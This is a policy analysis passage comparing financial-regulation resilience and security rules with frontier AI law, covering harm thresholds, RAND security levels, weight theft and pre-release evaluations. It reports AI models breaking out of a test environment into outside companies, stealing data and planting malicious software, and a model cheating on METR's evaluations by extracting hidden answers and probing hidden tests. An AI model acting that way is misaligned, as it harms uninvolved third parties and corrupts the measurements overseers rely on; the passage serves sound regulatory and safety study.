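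The developer must describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is still too high, the developer must strengthen the safeguards and assess the model again. If necessary, it must also restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it from the market.

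The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability tiers. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, when the company's own use of the model or its theft could already do damage.

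Dunmore has to ignore probability when setting its tolerance, whereas a developer following the EU code has to estimate it. A bank can assume that the worst has happened because its goal is to recover. For some AI risks, recovery would be impossible, so the developer has to make the event unlikely.

### How the law defines a catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

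- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's final act uses the same figures, although the legislature's 2025 version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Illinois's law follows the same template.

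The wording leaves gaps. If a model helps criminals carry out 2,000 break-ins that cost $1 million each, the total damage is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. The cyberattack clause also applies only if no human was meaningfully in charge, so it may not cover a hacker who directs the model step by step, however large the damage.

These figures determine which risks a developer must plan for, so they do not work like an impact tolerance. The laws leave each large developer to choose the capability thresholds at which it will act, and they do not specify how unlikely a catastrophe must be before a developer may go ahead.

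OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which predates SB 53, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is a much higher threshold than California's. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times over California's threshold but below OpenAI's.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no figures. It refers to significant effects on the EU market through a model's reach, or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the act also sets no numerical threshold for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Standards bodies and regulators will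 have to work out the levels over time.

### Harm that cannot be undone

An impact tolerance depends on harm starting small and growing as a disruption continues. The firm sets its limit below the time it takes for the harm to become intolerable, which is a little over six hours for Dunmore's payments.

Stolen model weights don't follow this pattern, because the loss is permanent as soon as the copy is complete. If the model is dangerous enough, t* is zero and no tolerance is short enough. The same is true when a model has given someone a workable method for making a biological weapon, because the person still has the method even if the developer closes the account within minutes.

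Nobody can adequately compensate the victims of an epidemic in the way a bank can usually compensate its customers. This contrast is not absolute, since a family that loses its house because a payment failed may never get it back, and a stolen model becomes less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can find.

Some of the code's remedies have the same weakness. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The duty to secure a model's weights ends once the developer publishes them. The developer therefore has to decide before publication whether the risk is acceptable, because it can't correct a mistake afterwards.

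The alternative to limiting duration is limiting probability, as aviation regulators do when they require a failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers would struggle to show anything comparable from experience. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance each year of having its model weights stolen, and that thefts are independent. The chance of no thefts in n developer-years is then 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Ten developers would therefore need about 30 years without a theft to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below 1%, and by then the models and the attackers would be very different.

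The best argument for capability tiers is that a regulator can't observe a small probability of disaster, but it can check whether a model finds software flaws at a certain rate and whether the required safeguards are in place. However, the tiers are only a substitute for a limit on harm. Two developers can agree that a model has reached a given tier and still disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance that someone will use it to kill people.

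### Time limits that would suit AI

Tolerances do fit AI failures that a developer can stop. The clearest case is an agent acting without permission. Alder, the hypothetical large developer from earlier, might run 1,000 agents that each take a significant action, such as sending a file or running a command, every ten seconds. That is 6,000 actions a minute, so if Alder needs 15 minutes to revoke the agents' access, they could take 90,000 actions first.

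Alder could set a tolerance of two minutes, or 12,000 actions. The clock should start at the first unauthorised action, because a developer with poor monitoring could easily meet a tolerance that started when staff noticed the problem. Alder would then map what revocation depends on, such as the staff on call and the systems that issue passwords to agents. It would test itself against severe but plausible scenarios, such as an agent that has copied its passwords to another company's server.

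A time limit can even help against theft of a model while the copying is under way. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes a second, a thief using that connection needs about 56 hours to copy it. The developer could set a tolerance of a few hours for detecting and cutting off the transfer.

The ordinary tolerance, a deadline for restoring a service, suits developers whose customers include hospitals and banks. It can conflict with safety, because a developer under pressure to restore its model within four hours may do so before repairing the safeguards. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a bank can't trust its data, and doesn't expect firms to act inappropriately to meet a tolerance. An AI rule should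 likewise let a developer miss the restoration deadline while it fixes a safety problem, without relaxing the deadline for revoking an agent's access.

### Failures that go unnoticed

A tolerance is of little use if nobody notices that the service has failed. This is a central concern of *The AI Resilience Gap*, in which Shelby argues that a firm can comply with rules on trustworthy AI and still not meet its resilience duties. Dunmore's fraud-screening model could satisfy all of those rules, and the bank would still have failed the test in which the supplier went down.

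Shelby thinks firms miss this because the staff who assess models and the staff responsible for resilience rarely share records. That is plausible, but he cites no survey showing how common it is.

Dunmore could also suffer a silent failure like that of Shelby's credit-scoring model. Suppose the supplier updates the fraud-screening model, and the new version approves fraudulent payments that the old one would have stopped. Shelby argues that a tolerance based on duration would record no breach, because every payment still goes out on time.

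He is right about a tolerance written only in hours, but the UK rules already go further. The Prudential Regulation Authority treats a service as outside its tolerance if it keeps running without sufficient integrity, so Dunmore's supervisor could object. The rules set no limit on the number of wrong decisions, however. Shelby would fill this gap by having firms regularly check a model against cases with known answers and decide in advance what error rate counts as failure.

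Dunmore could test the model on 1,000 known fraud cases each week. If the model normally catches 950, the bank might treat anything below 900 as a failure and switch to its old screening rules. A drop that large would almost never happen by chance, since the standard deviation is about seven. Shelby adds that a written fallback is worthless unless the firm pays for it and practises using it. He concedes that a model is much harder to monitor when an outside company runs it and can change it without notice, although a bank can still send it test cases.

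Frontier developers could apply the same method to the filters that block dangerous requests. A software update may weaken a filter while the service appears to work normally. A developer could therefore set a maximum share of known dangerous requests that may get through, and a maximum time to repair the filter if more than that get through.

### Who should set the limit

In British finance, the firm usually sets the limit and the regulator checks it. The firm's board must approve the written record of tolerances and tests. If the FCA thinks the firm's compliance is inadequate and discussion doesn't resolve the disagreement, it can use its statutory powers to require specific steps. For critical payments, where one bank's failure quickly affects others, the state set the limit itself. As of March 2024, this was the only limit the state had set, although the Bank of England said its committee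 would consider others.

AI developers have more freedom, because the EU code lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. They must set their criteria in advance, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers critical because it prevents them from loosening the criteria when they want to release a model. This constraint is useful, but a developer can still revise its framework between models if it records the changes and its reasons and keeps up with the state of the art.

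OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A bank could not justify a longer tolerance for disruption by pointing to a competitor's payment outage.

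The case for leaving decisions to developers is that they know more than regulators. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments start mainly with broad principles and close oversight, then add specific rules over time. They reason that safety practices are still new, that detailed rules would soon become outdated, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing them. They also assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest.

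Their argument is convincing for tests and safeguards. It is much weaker for the limit of acceptable harm, because deciding how much risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should bear doesn't require expertise in machine learning. Most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a safer company. The state should therefore decide which outcomes are intolerable and which capabilities no developer may release without approved safeguards. Developers can propose how to measure those capabilities, and the regulator can reject a poor measure.

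A government may well set the limit in the wrong place, or fail to update it as the technology changes. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with immediate emergency updates in very rare cases. Two years is a long time in AI, so a regulator that sets capability limits would probably need emergency updates more often than the experts intended.

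## Securing model weights, training systems and test environments

A developer can't recall stolen weights, so most of the protection has to be in place before anyone tries to take them. Banks follow long lists of security controls for the same purpose, and many of those controls would work at an AI company. Protection against the model itself is the hardest part to copy from banking.

### What a developer has to protect, and from whom

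The weights are the most obvious target because using a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less for running a model on a thousand tokens.

Training code and know-how are harder to guard than model weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the methods that improve AI systems are scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. A rival who learned the methods would still have to pay to train a model, which is a reason to protect the weights first.

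Some attackers would rather alter a model than steal it. They could tamper with the training data to plant behaviour that only appears later. Training systems therefore need protection against changes as well as copying. Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give staff and software access to all other systems, need the same protection. The developer also has to seal its sandboxes, the isolated environments where agents can run commands during training and tests without reaching outside systems.

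AI developers and banks face mostly the same kinds of attacker, including criminals, dishonest staff and foreign states, but a developer's own model may also be a threat. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a form of insider threat. The comparison is useful because a developer can limit a model's permissions and monitor it, as it would a new employee. But background checks and the threat of prosecution, which employers can also use with staff, do little to restrain a model.

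### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined one security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical controls it adds |
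|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and off personal devices, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
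| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret information, eight independent layers |

The biggest jump is between SL3 and SL4. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. A developer at SL3 is therefore exposed to fairly routine state espionage. Only a handful of operations would require SL5. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

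Strong security in one area doesn't compensate for a gap in another. If a developer encrypts its weights and guards its data centre but leaves a spare copy on an ordinary server, a thief can take that copy. A regulator should therefore judge a developer's security by the least protected route to the weights.

The experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about some details of SL3 and the whole approach to SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 controls would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and whether it can limit outgoing data without crippling legitimate use.

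Limiting outgoing data is much more useful for a model that only the developer's staff use than for one with millions of customers. To make copying the 2-terabyte model from the previous section take a year, the developer would have to limit outgoing traffic to 2 × 10¹² ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷, or about 63,000 bytes a second. An isolated research cluster might manage with that. But a public service that generates 1 million tokens a second, at roughly 4 bytes each, sends out 4 million bytes a second. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers could copy the entire model in under six days.

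RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, wants to give developers the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would cut the whole development network off from the internet and keep the weights in inner enclaves, each within a single facility. Large transfers between enclaves would have to use encrypted physical media. According to the draft, this may rule out training one model across distant data centres. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and it postpones measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend.

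### What developers disclose about their own level

The draft standard's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Their involvement suggests that both companies take SL5 seriously, but it is not evidence that either is close to meeting it.

An outsider can't easily find out how close developers are. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, one of the draft's authors said that developers' current levels are not public and gave only a personal estimate. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Keeping weights off personal devices is an SL2 control, so a developer that allowed this would fall short of a fairly modest standard.

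The companies' own labels are not a good substitute. Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard, adopted in May 2025, was meant to stop most criminal groups but did not cover sophisticated insiders or most state attackers. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so the two are not equivalent despite the similar names. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND-based levels for models that reach certain danger thresholds. These levels are targets, and the company's actual security could be higher or lower. Both companies' defences may also have improved since these documents were published.

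A precise account of a developer's weaknesses would help attackers. This is a fair argument for giving the details to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing them, but it doesn't justify keeping them from everyone.

### What the AI laws require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) makes this requirement somewhat more specific. A developer that signs it must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. A developer that doesn't expect a state to attack it could therefore leave states out, although it must consider its models' current and future capabilities when setting the goal.

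The code's controls require the developer to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. It must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. At least every six months, it must check which people and programs have access. The controls also include background checks on staff, sandboxes to stop models from copying themselves to outside systems, and checks for tampering with training data.

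A developer may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same purpose, but it must justify the change in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer must also explain in that report how far its security aligns with standards or guidance such as RAND's. The code exempts a model from the security duties if somebody has already published the weights of a more capable one. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

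Neither the act nor the final code requires a particular RAND level. The code's third draft set SL3 as the minimum, but the drafters removed it. METR (2025) based an early template for company safety frameworks on that draft. The summary of the template's August 2025 version, which follows the final code, refers only to protection against "threat actors". Removing the SL3 minimum gave developers more freedom, but it also removed the only part of the security goal that outsiders could have used to compare companies.

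California's SB 53 is looser. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute doesn't specify controls or a required level of security, so a company can comply with weak protections if its framework promises nothing stronger. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. New York and Illinois follow the same template.

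Publishing security promises puts some pressure on companies, because customers and journalists can compare what each company has promised. But they can't check whether the promised defences work, and a company gains no obvious commercial advantage from defending itself against a foreign intelligence agency.

### The control lists in DORA and New York's financial rules

Financial regulators go into more detail. DORA's technical standards also require firms to review access to critical systems at least every six months and to scan those systems for known flaws at least weekly.

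New York's financial cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, has applied since 2017 to banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. A 2023 amendment added stricter requirements, the last of which took effect in November 2025. A covered firm must now keep an inventory that records each system's owner, location and sensitivity. It must generally require multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses its systems, review access rights at least once a year, and promptly remove the access of people who leave.

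The firm's chief information security officer must report to the board at least annually. The board must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it and must confirm that management has allocated enough resources. By 15 April each year, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign a statement that it materially complied with the regulation in the previous calendar year. If it didn't, they must sign an acknowledgement that identifies the failures and gives a timetable for fixing them.

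The table compares these rules with the EU code, the most detailed of the AI instruments.

| Control | Financial rules | EU code for AI | Does the financial rule carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | All important systems and data | Every device and location holding unreleased weights | Yes |
| Access control | Least necessary access, regular reviews | Authorised people and software only, checks every six months | Yes, and it should cover AI agents |
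| Encryption | In storage and in transit; under DORA also in use where necessary | The same, with protection in use "as appropriate" | Yes |
| Patching | Regular scans and prompt repair | Regular updates | Yes, though repairs may interrupt long training runs |
| Backups | Protected copies and tests of recovery | No equivalent | Only in part |
| Board responsibility | The board oversees security and its funding | A board committee or independent body oversees systemic risk | Yes |
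| Annual certification | New York only, signed by two executives | None | Yes, as an addition |

Every backup of the weights is another target for thieves, so a developer should keep perhaps one and guard it well. It can keep more backups of its access logs, because investigators will need them after a theft and the thief will want to delete them.

Certification would be easy to add to the AI laws. Executives who have to sign have a reason to ask their staff for evidence, and those who admit failure instead give the regulator a list of unfinished work. The signature doesn't make a system secure, and an executive can sign in good faith without knowing about a forgotten server. In New York, the department that receives the certificates from banks will also house the new office for frontier AI, so the state already has people who know how to read them.

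Some AI controls have no real financial counterpart. AI developers may need to slow all outgoing data to make model weights impractical to steal, and to check billions of pages of training text for material that could plant hidden behaviour. Banks don't usually need to do either. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers screen all outside data before using it, but they concede that nobody can yet do this reliably against sophisticated attackers.

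Financial regulation has a partial counterpart to sandboxes for frontier models. DORA's technical standards require firms to separate their test systems from live ones, and EU rules on algorithmic trading require investment firms to test their algorithms away from live trading. Both rules address the risk that a faulty program might disrupt the firm's operations or the market, whereas a sandbox for a frontier model has to contain a program that may actively search for a way out.

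### Models that broke into other companies during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). In one case the models stole data, and in another they planted malicious software. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time.

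Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest case to April. The malicious software ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). Freedman and Hadfield also mention a more recent incident at Meta.

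Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it responded by halting its external cyber evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk training environments, where agents learn by trial and error, for several weeks. A pause stops the immediate danger, but the lasting remedy is to check that every environment is isolated, both before an agent starts work in it and while the agent runs.

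Existing controls cover most of what went wrong at Anthropic. The voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* tells developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, to assess the risk of each permission, and to carry out due diligence on outside providers. DORA would have required a bank to test and approve a change to its network before making it, and to set alerts for unusual activity. Either precaution might have caught the mistaken connection. The EU code's sandboxes would also have helped if the contractor had configured them properly.

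The purpose of these controls fits the Anthropic cases less well. The EU code calls for sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the developer's systems, and SB 53's cybersecurity clause protects the weights. In the Anthropic cases, nobody has reported that any weights left the company. The victims were outside companies that had not agreed to take part in a test. An AI security rule should therefore explicitly require developers to prevent their tests from reaching other people's systems, and to monitor outgoing connections closely enough to notice when a test does.

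This rule would make tests of hacking skills less realistic, because the model could not use all the tools and information that a real hacker would find online. Developers can copy much of this material into the sandbox in advance, but building a convincing imitation of the internet takes work. Until developers can show that their monitoring is reliable, protecting people outside the test should take priority over making the test realistic.

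Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act and argue that the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They are right about disclosure, but it happens after a failure. An outside verifier would have prevented the Anthropic break-ins only by inspecting the contractor's network settings, a routine check that a detailed rule can require.

### Detailed rules or outcomes

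New York's rule on multi-factor authentication is easy to audit because an examiner can ask for a list of accounts and look for those without it. But detailed rules become outdated. For years, many security standards required staff to change their passwords every few months. In 2017, the US standards agency NIST advised against this, partly because people responded by choosing weaker and more predictable passwords. A firm still bound by an older standard had to choose between complying with it and taking NIST's better advice.

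A rule that a developer must keep out criminal groups and insiders would have survived that change, but compliance is difficult to verify. A year without a known theft proves little because the most capable attackers often stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them, as RAND points out. The regulator therefore has to assess the defences directly, which takes skilled staff and can lead to long arguments with the developer's experts.

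Schuett and colleagues would start mainly with principles, partly because detailed rules can encourage companies to tick boxes. Their preference also rests partly on the assumption that many safety practices are still new, and they accept that more detailed rules may be better where their assumptions don't hold. Ordinary computer security is one such case, because companies have used inventories, patching and encryption for decades.

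AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is true of model capabilities and some defences against them, but much less true of the need to know where the weights are stored and who can copy them.

Regulators could turn most of the SL1 and SL2 controls into detailed rules now, because RAND's experts largely agreed on them. RAND warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and this matters most at the higher levels, where the experts disagreed. Their disagreement suggests that, at those levels, the regulator should specify the attacker that the developer must be able to stop and let the developer propose how.

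Both financial and AI rules have ways to keep detailed requirements from becoming too rigid. New York lets a firm's security chief approve an equally secure alternative to multi-factor authentication, in writing and subject to annual review. The EU code's provision for alternative controls works in much the same way. However, the code has no regulator-set minimum for how capable an attacker developers must defend against, so a developer can propose controls that are good against too weak an attacker.

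A regulator could tie that minimum to the model's capability. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, its developer might have to meet SL4, which means withstanding standard operations by state hackers. The regulator would have to announce this requirement early, because some of the necessary buildings and chips take years to plan and produce.

The cost would fall hardest on a company like Birch, the invented 60-person developer whose model finds software flaws as well as its largest rival's. Birch could not build an SL4 facility on revenue of $30 million. It would have to rent space in one that a larger company had built, and if none existed, it could not train such a model.

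## Testing a model before release

Even if a developer's servers are perfectly secure, customers could use its model to help them break into hospital computer systems. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. Banking has no exact equivalent, although supervisors test how banks would cope with a recession, and banks check the statistical models they use for lending and trading.

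### Choosing the threat and building the tasks

A tester starts by writing down who might cause the harm, how they would do it, and which part of the work the model would do for them. Suppose that Alder, the invented large developer, is worried about criminals who have bought a stolen staff password for a company's network but don't know how to get from that one account to control of the whole network. Alder needs to find out whether its model can do that part for them.

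The simplest hacking tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. They are cheap to run and easy to score. But each tests only one skill, and Alder's criminals would need to combine many skills over a long operation.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test much closer to Alder's threat. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking full control, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

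The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. A failure can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could attack the equipment.

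Biological threats are harder to test directly, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a real pathogen. Testers use substitutes, such as exam questions about laboratory work or trials in which novices attempt a harmless procedure, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. Such a trial can take months, and testers must still guess how well success with a harmless organism predicts success with a dangerous one.

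### Drawing out the model's full ability

A poor score may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. Testers therefore give the model suitable tools, plenty of tokens, and software that lets it run commands and keep notes. They also need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals may hide what the model can do.

Test results depend heavily on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the network attack, and results were still improving at that limit. On its shorter tasks it allows only 2.5 million, which keeps scores comparable between models but, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges, understates what they can do. Even with the lower limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks every time, so they can no longer be used to measure how much better the next model is.

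A regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous should want it tested with the higher token budget, because a serious attacker would use that much. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 100 million tokens cost $1,000, which a criminal group could easily afford.

### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that gave three very different estimates of the model's "50% time horizon". This is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

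GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work.

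| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

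Whether to score a model's cheating on a test as success or failure depends on what the tester wants to know. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. But a regulator worried about hacking has reason to count some of it as success, because finding and exploiting a hole in the test is a kind of hacking. The tester should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, so that a developer can't pick whichever rule keeps its model below the threshold.

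METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement rather than a test result.

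OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on its confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How much ten runs can show

Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 26%. Ten straight failures are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time. With 100 straight failures, the upper limit falls to about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 straight failures, by the same calculation used earlier for thefts of weights.

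AISI's results need the same caution. The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate is roughly 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer one would appear about 18% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to finish the industrial simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement.

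Cost does not justify small samples in automated tests. At $1,000 a run, 299 runs cost about $300,000, a small expense for Alder. The lack of independence between runs is a bigger problem, because 299 attempts on one simulated network mostly show how the model does on that network. A tester needs many different networks, and each takes skilled people a long time to build.

Even a 1% success rate may not be low enough. Someone who ran 300 independent attempts against similar targets would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real defenders would probably notice many of the failed attempts, but a criminal group needs to find only one company that fails to notice them.

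### Safeguards, safety cases and retesting

If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer has to add safeguards and test it again. It needs both results because the test without safeguards shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, while the test with them shows what a customer could do. If the model is still too dangerous with safeguards, the developer can restrict access to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

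The developer then has to explain why this evidence justifies release. Companies in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to show that it has found and controlled the major hazards, not just followed a list of rules.

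Suppose Alder's model, tested without safeguards, completes a simulated network attack in 4 of 10 attempts. Alder can't argue that the model is incapable of such an attack, so its case for release has to rest on the safeguards.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters block nearly every request to carry out the attack | Outside testers spend four weeks trying to get past them | Someone publishes a new way around the filters |
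| Staff close an abusive account before an attack can finish | Timed drills | An attacker splits the work among many accounts |
| Nobody can run the model without the filters | An audit of the security of the weights | A theft |

The last column is the most useful because it shows when Alder should withdraw or revise its case. It is also the one a rushed company is most likely to skimp on. In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the engineers who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the hazard that destroyed it.

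A safety case also goes out of date as the model changes. AISI tested two versions of a model, both called Mythos Preview, and notes that a later iteration of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. The first version managed 3 in 10 and the later one 6 in 10, so a release decision based on the first would have relied on an outdated result.

Repeating every test after every update would be wasteful. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from its earlier finding that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that spread on their own. It then judged that the new model had no critical changes to its design, training incentives or what it could act on. METR also estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

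Reduced testing is reasonable for small changes to a model, as long as the developer returns to full testing when a test result rises sharply. A developer should also retest a model when giving it new tools, since these can make it more dangerous without any further training.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers that follow the code of practice must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model and, in most cases, involve independent outside evaluators. These developers choose the tests and the passing level themselves, within the limits covered earlier.

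California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois let each large developer choose its tests in its safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model in California must publish a summary of its assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. As with security, the law sets no minimum standard for testing, so a developer could comply by running a weak test ten times.

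*Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, defends California's approach as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before legislators settle on stricter rules. It also argues that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. The defence is reasonable for a first law, but the evidence will be much less useful if each company chooses its own tasks, token budgets and scoring rules.

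### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced hacking abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and the government and developer can choose those partners together.

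The wording allows the government's access to begin 30 days before a developer gives the model to selected partners, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release to the public. If Alder planned to give its model to selected partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September.

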